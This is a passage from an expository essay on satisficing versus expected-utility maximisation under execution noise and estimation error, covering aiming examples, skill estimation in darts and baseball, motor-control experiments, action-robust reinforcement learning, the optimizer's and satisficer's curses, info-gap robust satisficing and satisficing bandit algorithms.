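The maximiser accounts for the size of every payoff but ignores their spread. With w = 1, an aim of 4/7 (about 0.57) has an expected payoff of 4, although the agent has a 21% chance of losing 10. The maximiser ranks this aim equal to an aim of 3, which earns 4 every time. The threshold rule with α = 4 accepts both. If a single loss would ruin the agent, its utility should be lower than −10, and the maximiser would then rank the aim of 3 higher.

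Noise also narrows the satisficer's choice of aims. With α = 4, the aims that are certain to succeed run from 1 to 4 when w = 1, but only from 2 to 3 when w = 2. At w = 2.5, the only one left is 2.5, which is also the maximiser's choice. When w is above 2.5, no aim is certain to succeed. Under Simon's 1955 rule, the agent then rejects every aim until it lowers α, while under the target-probability rule it still chooses the aim most likely to succeed.

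### When is better planning worth the trouble?

A less thoughtful agent might always aim at 0.5 because that is the middle of the best region. Comparing it with a maximiser of the same accuracy gives the value of planning:

| w | Maximiser's expected payoff | Expected payoff from aiming at 0.5 | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
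| 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An agent gains most from planning for its own execution errors when it is moderately accurate. A very accurate agent gains nothing because its misses are harmless, while a very inaccurate one gains little because its actions scatter so widely that one aim is nearly as good as another.

Archibald, Altman and Shoham also used simulated billiards in 2010 to investigate whether higher execution skill rewards more strategic play (Archibald, 2011, *Skill and billiards*). They separated an agent's ability to plan shots from its precision in carrying them out, and compared agents with different levels of each.

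Billiards is harder to analyse than the line example because each shot also determines where the balls are for the next one. An accurate player can use this to set up a sequence of shots, so accuracy can make planning more valuable in a way that the line example leaves out. The pattern in the table is therefore not a general law, but it does show that more accuracy needn't increase the benefit of planning, even when the planner makes no mistakes.

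### Estimating skill from what an agent does

To choose an aim, the agent needs to know its own w, or at least have beliefs about it. If it remembers where it aimed, it can estimate w by subtracting each target from where the action landed and measuring the spread of the differences. A coach or teammate who doesn't know the targets can't do this.

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, deal with this by estimating accuracy and decision-making together. They describe accuracy by σ, the standard deviation of the error, and decision-making by a number λ. An agent chooses target t with probability

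P(t | σ, λ) = e^(λV(t, σ)) / Σ_t′ e^(λV(t′, σ)),

where V(t, σ) is the expected reward from aiming at t with accuracy σ. If λ = 0, the agent chooses at random. As λ grows, it approaches a maximiser.

The method starts with equal probabilities for many pairs of σ and λ. After each observed action x, it multiplies the probability of each pair by

Σ_t P(t | σ, λ) × φ(x; t, σ),

where φ is the bell-curve density of landing at x after aiming at t. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Pairs that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

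Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the method on simulated players in three versions of darts: one played on a line, one on a round board whose numbers they reshuffled before every throw, and a countdown from 201 points that had to end on a double. Each test had 1,000 observed throws. On the round boards, which had a radius of 170 mm, σ ranged from 3 to 150.5 mm.

Some simulated players always maximised expected reward. Others did so only some of the time and otherwise chose at random, and others followed the formula for P(t | σ, λ). Simpler methods that assumed good decisions could estimate the maximisers' accuracy. For the partly random players on the line and the reshuffled board, only the joint method brought the average squared error close to zero.

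A fourth type of player was deceptive. It aimed as far from the best target as it could while keeping a set fraction of the highest expected reward. On both round boards, the joint method estimated this player's accuracy better than the rival methods did, but less well than it estimated the other players' accuracy. Archibald calls hiding one's skill this way "hustling", after the pool-hall trick.

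The deceptive player's standard resembles a threshold rule with α set to a fraction of the best expected reward. A real satisficer, with no wish to deceive, might also settle on a target far from the best one. It could therefore similarly mislead an observer who assumes that every player tries to maximise and sometimes fails.

Decision-making was harder to estimate than accuracy. To compare different types of player, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera used the score

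(r_A − r_U) / (r_M − r_U),

where r_A is the expected reward of the player's targets, r_U that of random targets, and r_M the highest possible. A random player scores 0 and a maximiser scores 1. On the reshuffled board, the estimates were very inaccurate when σ was above about 100 mm. With that much noise, an onlooker has little chance of telling from the throws alone whether a player is maximising, satisficing or guessing.

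Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also applied their methods to baseball, where a pitcher picks a target in or near the strike zone and often misses it. For each pitch, they used a model of the batter to assign an expected utility to every location where the ball might cross home plate. As on the line, the best target moves as the errors grow.

Nobody knows a professional pitcher's true accuracy, so the researchers compared estimates for the ten pitchers who allowed the fewest walks per inning in 2021 with estimates for the ten who allowed the most, using up to 1,000 fastballs of each type per pitcher. Estimates that often separated the two groups would count as reasonable. This test is lenient because it leaves out everyone in the middle, and walks depend on more than accuracy.

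The 2024 model also assumes that a player's errors are equally large in every direction, that accuracy never changes, and that players know their own accuracy. In a follow-up, Nieves-Rivera and Archibald drop the first two assumptions. Their program keeps many guesses about a player's skill, gives more weight to those that fit the latest action, and shifts them slightly after each observation in case the player's skill has changed. It can therefore represent a darts player who misses more vertically than horizontally, or a pitcher who tires. The third assumption, that players know their own accuracy, is harder to defend, at least for people.

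### Do people allow for their own errors?

Psychologists have tested this with quick reaching movements. In an early experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, people touched a screen on which a green circle partly overlapped a red one. Touching green earned a reward and touching red brought a penalty, so aiming away from the centre of the green circle could increase their expected gain. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) reports that people's choices in such experiments were close to those that maximise expected gain.

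*Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* supports the same conclusion. It calculated each adult's best aim from that person's own precision, for two sizes of penalty and two distances between the circles. The slope of actual aims against best aims was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the best aims accounted for only about half of the variation in actual aims, so adults were much closer to the optimum on average than each person was in each condition.

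In another pointing experiment, people reached for a target while defenders jumped at random and might catch them. The participants had to choose a side of the target and an exact aim point. After about 600 trials, their performance approached the optimum. They mostly chose the better side and adjusted their aim within it to increase their gain.

This result has two possible explanations. People may have learned how the defenders' jumps were distributed and worked out the best aim from that. Or they may have memorised which aim worked against each arrangement of defenders, which would not help them with a new arrangement. The researchers ran a second experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

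An experiment that added artificial noise to finger position provides evidence that people can do more than memorise. People adjusted to the new level of noise in fewer than 120 trials. When they then saw new arrangements of rewards and penalties, they shifted their aim on the first trial, with no detectable trend afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless doubted that such results proved that people know their own errors, because someone with only a rough idea of them could still choose a nearly optimal aim in many of these tasks. In their experiment, people first practised quick reaches and then chose between targets of different shapes and sizes. Someone who believes they make smaller errors horizontally than vertically should prefer tall targets to wide ones. People's choices showed that their beliefs about their own errors were markedly inaccurate.

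People also aim badly when a miss on one side is worse than a miss on the other, as it is on the line. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports this for the timing of movements. Practice may not correct this error. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, participants still chose poorly after 2,250 trials. Several moved towards a reference time instead of the time that was best for them. The researchers suggest these participants may have been following a rule of thumb.

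An agent that knows the size of its errors may still aim poorly. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* describes participants who made quick out-and-back movements with a pen to earn as many points as they could. Showing them their own variability did not improve their choices, so ignorance of their errors can't have been the whole problem. They may have had trouble using that information to choose a better aim.

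A person might also settle for less than the best aim because finding the best one takes time. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* allows for this by comparing people with an agent that can process only a limited amount of information. Participants did a pointing task in which the time they had to react varied. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, a choice with less than the highest expected gain may still be the best the agent can manage in the time available.

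Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) write in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* that there is no consensus on whether people can use information about their own variability to optimise their movements. The experiments give stronger evidence that people often come close to maximising expected gain than that they do so by calculating and comparing expected gains.

### An agent that misjudges its own noise

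Suppose that an agent on the line knows the payoffs but thinks that w is 1 when it is 2. To maximise its expected payoff, it aims at 1. A quarter of its actions then land in the loss region, and its expected payoff is 2 instead of the 7 it predicted. Aiming at 2 would have given it an expected payoff of 5.5.

In the opposite case, w is 1 but the agent thinks it is 2. It aims at 2 and earns 4 every time, when it could have expected 7. Underestimating the noise reduces the expected payoff by 3.5 and overestimating it reduces the payoff by 3. These reductions are similar, but only the agent that underestimates the noise ever loses 10.

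A satisficer can do better than an overconfident maximiser. With α = 4 and a belief that w = 1, it accepts any aim from 1 to 4. If it picks one at random and w is really 2, its expected payoff is 4, twice the maximiser's. This is because the maximiser aims at the edge of the region it believes is safe, while most of the satisficer's acceptable aims are further from the loss. But when the belief is correct, the satisficer's expected payoff is only 4.5, against the maximiser's 7.

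Much of this protection comes from choosing at random. A satisficer who considers aims from left to right and takes the first acceptable one also aims at 1, with the same expected payoff as the overconfident maximiser. Robust satisficing protects the agent deliberately, by choosing the aim that tolerates the most noise. An agent that wants at least 4 should aim at 2.5, which is certain to succeed for every w up to 2.5. If w turns out to be 1, this choice gives up 3 in expected payoff.

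A maximiser can also protect itself by accounting for its uncertainty about w. If it considers w = 1 and w = 2 equally likely, its average expected payoff is 4.5 for an aim of 1, 4.75 for an aim of 2, and 4.375 for an aim of 2.5. It therefore aims at 2, as it would if it were certain that w = 2. It would choose the same aim for any probability of w = 2 above about 46%.

The overconfident maximiser therefore erred by treating a guess about w as a fact, and averaging over the possible values of w corrects this. Averaging still requires probabilities for those values, which a new robot or an injured athlete may have little basis for estimating. Robust satisficing doesn't need these probabilities, but it does need a value for α, and if α is too low, the agent can settle for a safe 4 when it is accurate enough to get more.

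### Planning for the worst error

Some researchers go further and assume that errors will do as much damage as possible. This approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act in each situation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions, both of which treat the agent's errors as the moves of an adversary.

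In their probabilistic version, the agent's intended action goes ahead with probability 1 − ρ. With probability ρ, the adversary chooses the action instead. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total future reward if action a is carried out in situation s. The value of being in s is then

V(s) = (1 − ρ) max_a Q(s, a) + ρ min_a Q(s, a).

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent intends in s, so in a single decision the agent chooses as if it never made mistakes. On the line, it would aim anywhere from 0 to 1. The adversary affects behaviour only over several steps, by making the agent avoid situations where one bad action would be disastrous.

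Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 6. The short route includes one step along a ledge, where the robot's intended move fails 10% of the time and sends it in one of four directions. One direction leads to a fall worth −100, and the other three are harmless. If the four directions are equally likely, the robot falls with probability 0.025 and the short route is worth 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 7.25, so a maximiser takes it. If an adversary picks the direction, every failure is a fall and the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot takes the long route.

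In Tessler and colleagues' other version, the adversary alters the agent's action instead of replacing it. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the executed action is (1 − ρ)a + ρb. They compare this to a constant force, such as a robot being heavier than expected, and the probabilistic version to a sudden push. In the probabilistic version, the agent always has an optimal policy that uses one fixed action for each situation. When the adversary can alter every action, the agent may have to randomise, as a penalty taker does to stop the goalkeeper from knowing where the ball will go.

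On the line, the closest equivalent is an adversary that picks any error between −w and w, with the agent following maximin. With w = 1, every aim from 1 to 4 has a worst-case payoff of 4, so a maximin agent accepts the same aims as a satisficer with α = 4. With w = 3, no aim can guarantee more than 0. Aiming at 3 has an expected payoff of 4.33 under random errors, but a maximin agent ranks it no higher than aiming at 50, which always earns nothing.

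In practice, training against an adversary can still work well. Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots, alternating between improving the robot and improving the adversary. They tuned the settings on a hopping robot and then used them on other tasks. They tested the robots by changing their mass or replacing some of their chosen actions with random ones. On most tasks, both versions of the training did better than a standard learning method.

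They also did better on most tasks when nothing disturbed the robots, so the standard method must have fallen short of the policy with the highest expected reward. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, a constraint that stops a learner from fitting its training experience too closely. The results are good evidence for adversarial training as a way to learn, but they don't show that an agent with an accurate model of its errors should plan for the worst.

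The adversary can also be too strong. For the hopping robot, the probabilistic version did best with ρ between 0.1 and 0.15. On a pole-balancing task, it did worse than the standard method. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this was either because the settings came from a different task or because the adversary interfered so much that the agent could not learn to balance the pole.

Later work has made the probabilistic version more efficient to learn. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) presents an algorithm for tasks that come in separate episodes and proves that, up to constant and similar factors, no algorithm can guarantee to learn the worst-case policy from fewer trials. The proof assumes the worst-case criterion, so it doesn't help an agent decide whether to adopt that criterion.

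Whether an agent should plan for average or worst-case errors depends largely on where the errors come from. If ordinary interference destroys 10% of a wireless relay's packets, it affects important and unimportant packets alike, so the relay can plan for the average. A rival with a jammer could target the most important packets. The relay would measure the same 10% failure rate in both cases, but the worst-case calculation is more accurate against the jammer.

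## Does aiming for good enough protect against wrong estimates?

The agent on the line knew what every landing place was worth and was unsure only about its own accuracy. Most agents also have to estimate payoffs, and some of their estimates will be too high. A maximiser picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is often high partly by luck. Satisficing has the same problem, because a satisficer also accepts options based on their estimates, even though it doesn't seek out the highest one.

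### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has three options, each truly worth 0. Its estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a maximiser who takes it at face value expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average overstatement rises from 0.56 with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

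The options don't have to be equally good. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates, and let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

v̂_i − v_i ≥ v̂_i − v_j ≥ v̂_j − v_j.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than j, and the second because no estimate is higher than i's. The last quantity averages 0, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. This proof appears in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

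The bias shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because luck then has less influence on which option ranks highest. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average overstatement is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The overstatement figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the bias look much smaller.

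Errors do less harm when they affect the options similarly. In a prisoner's dilemma without execution noise, a player who overestimates its partner's chance of cooperating by 0.1 overvalues defecting by 0.4 and cooperating by 0.3. Most of the error is common to both actions, so the estimated difference between them is off by only 0.1.

An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The curse leads to bad choices when the agent compares that option with a payoff it knows for certain, or when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an agent choosing between the three worthless options and a sure payoff of 0.5 would give up the sure payoff about two times in three, because the highest estimate exceeds 0.5 that often.

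### The satisficer's curse

Now let the agent look at worthless options one at a time and take the first whose estimate exceeds c. The average estimate of an accepted option is

∫_c^∞ x φ(x) dx / (1 − Φ(c)) = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)),

where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the area to its left. Since the true value is 0, this is also the average overstatement. It is 0.80 at c = 0, 1.53 at c = 1 and 2.37 at c = 2.

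With c = 1, the satisficer looks at 6.3 options on average before accepting one. A maximiser who looked at six and took the best would overstate its value by 1.27, so the satisficer is more disappointed here. This is because the best estimate the maximiser finds is sometimes modest, whereas the satisficer keeps looking until an estimate meets its threshold.

A very low bar does help. At c = −2, nearly every option passes, so the average overstatement is only 0.06. But the agent then hardly uses its estimates, and it would do almost as well by choosing at random.

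Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, defines the curse as the overvaluation that results when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Marks calls it more general than two related curses, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The three are related because the highest estimate can be treated as one that has exceeded a threshold set by the other estimates.

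Both kinds of selection occur together when a program tests changes to itself. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time. The program took the version that scored best on a small set of test questions and kept it if it beat the current one. After the first rewrite, 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the program used the same 16 questions throughout, its final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

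### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent believed about options of this kind before it studied them. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and that an estimate's error has variance e². Given the estimate v̂, the expected true value is

m + s² / (s² + e²) × (v̂ − m).

The noisier the estimate, the further this formula pulls it back towards m. With m = 0 and s² = 1, consider two options:

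| | Estimate | Noise variance | Weight on the estimate | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

A maximiser that takes the estimates at face value chooses option 1, and one that corrects them chooses option 2. A satisficer that requires a raw estimate of 4.5 makes the same mistake as the first maximiser. If it requires only 3, it accepts both options, although only option 2 has an expected value that high.

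If the prior is right, the correction removes the curse for both maximising and satisficing. Whatever the estimates are, an option's true value equals its corrected value on average, so the agent isn't disappointed on average whether it chooses the option with the highest corrected value or accepts the first one above α.

For a decision about whether to make a change, the correction amounts to a higher bar. If the average change does harm, so that m is negative, a change has a positive expected effect only when

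v̂ > −m × e² / s².

Suppose rewriting a program's instructions lowers its accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points for true effects and 4 points for measurement errors. A rewrite is then worth keeping only if its measured gain is more than 8 points. A maximiser would therefore calculate an aspiration level from these figures and apply it.

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the agent may have no way to get the probabilities. Sometimes the agent can estimate them from the options themselves. If the estimates of many similar options have a variance of 5 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hu and Tang tried this within single runs. With 16 test questions, the winners' average measured advantage differed from their average advantage on fresh questions by 5.0 points. Shrinking the measured advantages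 brought the two averages within 0.6 points of each other.

That success did not carry over to whole runs, where none of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored better. One possible reason is that the current version's score is partly due to luck, which already makes it harder for later versions to replace it. An agent facing a stranger may also have no similar cases to learn from.

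### Robust satisficing

Ben-Haim's own proposal, info-gap decision theory, does without probabilities. The agent starts from its best estimates and asks how wrong they could be before an option fails to deliver α. Let h, the horizon of error, measure how far the true values may lie from the estimates. The robustness of action a is

ĥ(a, α) = the largest h at which the worst possible payoff of a is still at least α.

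A robust satisficer chooses the action with the greatest robustness. Suppose that option A has an estimated payoff of 10 and a worst payoff of 10 − 4h, while option B has an estimate of 8 and a worst payoff of 8 − h. Setting each worst payoff equal to α gives the robustness:

| Required payoff α | Robustness of A: (10 − α)/4 | Robustness of B: 8 − α | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | B |
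| 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | A |

B's robustness is 0 in the last row because even its estimated payoff is below 9. A maximiser who trusts the estimates always chooses A. The robust satisficer chooses B whenever it needs less than about 7.33, because B can then tolerate a larger error than A. The formula also shows that a higher requirement leaves less margin for error, and an agent that requires the full 10 has no margin.

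Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that people should choose this way when they can't put meaningful probabilities on what might happen. In their example, a student choosing between colleges can score each one on everything that matters to her and weight the scores. But she is guessing how good each department is, how much she will care about it in two years, and whether she will get on with her roommate. If she invents probabilities for these things, she may only hide how little she knows about them.

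The student can ask which college would still be satisfactory if many of her guesses were wrong. If Brown has three biologists in her field and Swarthmore has one, Brown could lose a professor and still suit her. Schwartz and colleagues stress that their argument differs from Simon's, which is about the burden of calculation. The student lacks information that no amount of calculation would supply.

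They also answer the suggestion that she could include robustness in her utility function and maximise that. The new function would also depend on estimates, such as how much the outcomes vary, and those could be wrong too. She would still need to ask how much error her choice could tolerate. They deny that this leads to an endless regress, provided that she is willing to judge what she does and doesn't know.

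This judgement matters more than the college example suggests. Counting departures treats the loss of one professor as an equal step at both colleges, which would be misleading if Brown's three biologists worked as a team and were likely to leave together. In the numerical example, the 4 that multiplies h for option A reflects the same judgement. If it were 2, A would have a robustness of 1.5 at α = 7, and the agent would choose A instead of B. Robust satisficing doesn't require probabilities, but the agent must still decide how large an error in one estimate counts as equal to a given error in another.

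### When robustness tracks the probability of success

If the agent gets these relative sizes right, robustness can show which option is most likely to succeed. Suppose that each option's true payoff is v̂ + csZ. Here s is the multiplier of h (4 for A and 1 for B), c is a positive number that is the same for every option, and Z is a random error with the same distribution for every option. Then

Pr(payoff ≥ α) = Pr(Z ≥ −ĥ/c).

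The right side rises with ĥ, so the more robust option is at least as likely to reach α. The agent can use this result without knowing c or the shape of the distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve and c = 1, the chances of getting at least 6 are 84% for A and 98% for B. The chances of getting at least 7.5 are 73% for A and 69% for B, so A is now ahead, as it is in the robustness ranking.

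Ben-Haim's general condition, which he calls coherence, is roughly that the agent allows for wider errors on the options where actual errors are larger. If the agent instead allows for wider errors on the options with more predictable payoffs, choosing the most robust option can be a mistake.

When the condition holds, robust satisficing leads to the same choice as the target-probability rule, so it achieves one kind of expected-utility maximisation with less information.

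The formula also assumes that each estimate is the average true value given everything the agent knows, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to doubt this. For the two options with estimates of 5 and 4 and noise variances of 4 and 0.25, suppose the multipliers of h are the standard deviations, 2 and 0.5. Option 2 is then more robust for any α below 3.67, so robust satisficing agrees with the Bayesian correction without using a prior. But robust satisficing only adds a margin for error around each estimate and doesn't correct an inflated one. At α = 4 it favours option 1, which has a robustness of 0.5 while option 2 has none, even though under the prior used earlier option 1 has a 0.04% chance of being worth at least 4, against 3.7% for option 2.

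### Voters who don't know how others will vote

Schwartz and colleagues think robust satisficing suits many strategic decisions, because a player often has no relevant history from which to estimate what the others will do. In an election, for example, a voter whose favourite is unlikely to win can vote sincerely for the favourite or strategically for a more popular second choice.

Davidovitch and Ben-Haim showed in *Robust satisficing voting* (2010; abstract in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, 2010) that a voter who wants a good enough expected utility, and who distrusts the probabilities behind it, may lean towards voting sincerely. This could explain why strategic voting is less common than it would be if everyone maximised expected utility.

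A simple case shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a voter values the three candidates at 10, 6 and 0, and the candidate with the most votes wins. She estimates that a vote for her second choice has 5 chances in a million of electing that candidate instead of the worst one, and 1 in a million of electing that candidate instead of her favourite. Her expected gain over not voting is 5 × 6 − 1 × 4 = 26 millionths of a unit. A vote for her favourite has 1 chance in a million of electing the favourite over each rival, so it gains only 1 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 14 millionths, and a maximiser votes strategically for her second choice.

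But if her estimates are badly wrong, the strategic vote may be more likely to defeat her favourite than to stop the worst candidate, in which case its expected gain is negative. A sincere vote can never do worse than staying at home, however wrong her estimates are, so a voter who only wants her vote to do no harm should vote sincerely. If she wants a gain of at least 20 millionths, only the strategic vote offers that on her own estimates.

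Sincere voting is weak evidence that people choose in this way, since some voters may simply like to support their favourite. Other rules can also account for behaviour that is hard to explain by expected utility. Sniedovich points to a 1974 paper in which Ferejohn and Fiorina explained why so many people vote at all by assuming that voters minimise their greatest possible regret.

### Is it maximin around a doubtful estimate?

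Sniedovich, an operations researcher and severe critic of info-gap theory, argues that it isn't new. Schwartz and colleagues describe maximin as "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing, but Sniedovich replies that robust satisficing derives from maximin. He is right about the mathematics, because robust satisficing can be written as a maximin game. The agent chooses an option and an error bound h, and an adversary then picks any error up to h. The agent scores h if the payoff is still at least the required payoff α, and nothing otherwise. The maximin choice in this game is the most robust option.

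Schwartz and colleagues reply that an agent sometimes can't say what the worst possible outcome is, and that the aim is a satisfactory result in many circumstances, not protection against the worst one. One practical difference is that maximin, in its usual form, requires a limit on the error, while robust satisficing requires a target. With options A and B, an agent using maximin chooses A if h can't exceed 0.5 and B if h can reach 1. The choice switches at h = 0.67, where both options have a worst payoff of 7.33. An investor who needs a million dollars to retire may know that target much better than the limit on the error, so robust satisficing is useful to them whether or not it is new.

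Sniedovich's more damaging charge is that robustness depends only on the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100 and the agent's estimate is 50. Option C is satisfactory everywhere except between 52 and 53. Option D is satisfactory only between 40 and 60. C has a robustness of 2 and D of 10, so the robust satisficer picks D, which fails across four-fifths of the range. This choice is sensible if the estimate is fairly good. But Schwartz and colleagues recommend the rule for radical uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess.

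Their answer to the regress objection is that an agent must be willing to judge what it knows, and this is also the best reply available here. An agent can reasonably use robust satisficing when it has some confidence in its estimate but no idea how likely different errors are. But if it has no confidence in the estimate, it has no reason to measure errors from it.

Sniedovich also objects that the theory doesn't explain how to decide what is good enough. A higher α means less robustness, so the agent can't choose α sensibly without knowing how much robustness it gives up. It could find this out by calculating the robustness for several values of α, as in the table for A and B. It would still have to decide how much robustness to trade for a higher payoff, and the theory provides no rule for that.

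### Counting the possibilities instead

The natural objection to option D is that C is satisfactory over far more of the range. *Robust Decision Making*, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, is closer to the reasoning behind this objection. Analysts simulate policies in many possible futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess the method as a decision rule in *Tough enough?* but leave info-gap theory aside.

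In their version, each probability distribution that the evidence allows is like a committee member who approves every option whose expected utility is satisfactory under that distribution. The option with the most approvals wins. For a player facing a stranger, the members could be different forecasts of what the stranger will do.

They worry mainly that "most" requires a way of measuring how much of the committee approves, and that this measure may itself be a probability distribution. If half the weight goes to a forecast that the stranger will cooperate with probability 0.2, and half to a forecast of 0.8, the overall probability is 0.5, which the agent could use to maximise expected utility after all.

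Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights would be probabilities if exactly one forecast were correct and the agent didn't know which. But some philosophers hold that an agent with poor evidence should have no precise probabilities, so no single forecast is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, partly because supporters of the method often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. The reply isn't available if the agent counts possible futures instead of forecasts, since exactly one future will happen. An agent that counts futures equally and chooses the option that is acceptable in the most of them is following the target-probability rule with equal probabilities.

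Another worry is that a satisficing standard may permit an option that is worse than some alternative in every possible future. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is easy to fix by treating robustness as a necessary condition and ruling out such options separately.

Satisficing can also stop similar options from splitting the vote. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefers a tax alone. If each member votes only for the option with the highest expected utility, the combined policy wins. But if that policy is split into two versions with slightly different subsidies, and each gets 30%, the tax alone wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it. If members instead approve every option above a fixed standard, those who approve of one version will usually approve of the other, and splitting the policy doesn't change the tax's share.

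This is a good reason to prefer counting "good enough" votes to counting "best" votes, but not to prefer satisficing to expected-utility maximisation. An agent that can weigh the committee's members can also average their expected utilities, and splitting a policy doesn't affect those averages. Mogensen and Thorstad themselves say the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule is that another voting method, with no threshold, may be better.

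They add that the method is too new to have a track record in long-term policy, so the case for it has to rest on arguments like these.

### Learning from noisy trials

An agent that can try its options repeatedly is better off, because its estimates improve. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent pulls one of K arms and receives a random payoff. Each arm has a fixed average payoff that the agent doesn't know. If each arm stands for an intended action, its average includes the effect of execution noise.

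Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the total shortfall from always pulling the best arm. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, study satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls from the aspiration level:

satisficing regret = E[Σ_t max(α − r(X_t), 0)],

where r(X_t) is the average payoff of the arm pulled in round t. In one of their experiments, the arms average 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and α is 0.93. Pulling the third arm adds 0.13 to satisficing regret and 0.2 to ordinary regret. Pulling the best arm adds nothing to either.

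Their method, SELECT, works in rounds of increasing length. It first runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks a candidate at random from the pulls that the algorithm made, so arms that the algorithm favoured are more likely to come up. It then pulls the candidate a set number of times to get a decent estimate. After that, it keeps pulling the same arm as long as

average payoff so far − √(4 log n / n) ≥ α,

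where n is the number of these test pulls. When the left side drops below α, a new round begins. The subtraction guards against the satisficer's curse, because a lucky run isn't enough to keep an arm unless its average clears α by a margin. The margin shrinks as the evidence accumulates.

If the best arm's average r* is above the aspiration level α, the satisficing regret of SELECT stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays. With K arms, the limit is roughly K/(r* − α), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it grows as α approaches r*. Feng and colleagues also proved that, for any gap r* − α and a long enough run, every algorithm has a satisficing regret of at least a constant times 1/(r* − α) on some problem with two arms.

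If no arm can reach α, SELECT has about the same guarantee on ordinary regret as the learning algorithm it uses internally. For common algorithms, regret then grows no faster than about √(KT) over T rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In the experiment with four arms, Feng and colleagues also tried an impossible α of 1.5. SELECT then had roughly the same ordinary regret as Thompson sampling, the standard method it used internally.

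The fixed limit applies only to shortfalls below α. With α = 0.75, an agent that settled on the arm averaging 0.8 would have no further satisficing regret, but its ordinary regret would grow by 0.2 per round, or 1,000 over 5,000 rounds. The guarantees also assume that each arm's average never changes, so they don't cover a partner or opponent who adapts to what the agent does.

Nor does every satisficing learner cope with an impossible target. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that scores each arm by

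(share of pulls so far) × (average payoff − α)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. If every arm falls short of α, all the scores are negative, and a rarely pulled arm has a score close to 0. The agent therefore keeps returning to neglected arms and never settles. In simulations with eight arms and α = 1, the highest possible payoff, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Lowering α in response to the observed payoffs reduced it.

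The same rule keeps ordinary regret within a fixed limit if α lies between the averages of the best and second-best arms. Only the best arm is then good enough, so satisficing and maximising both mean choosing that arm. But an agent can't deliberately set α there without knowing a lot about the arms. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) describes the choice of threshold as an open problem.

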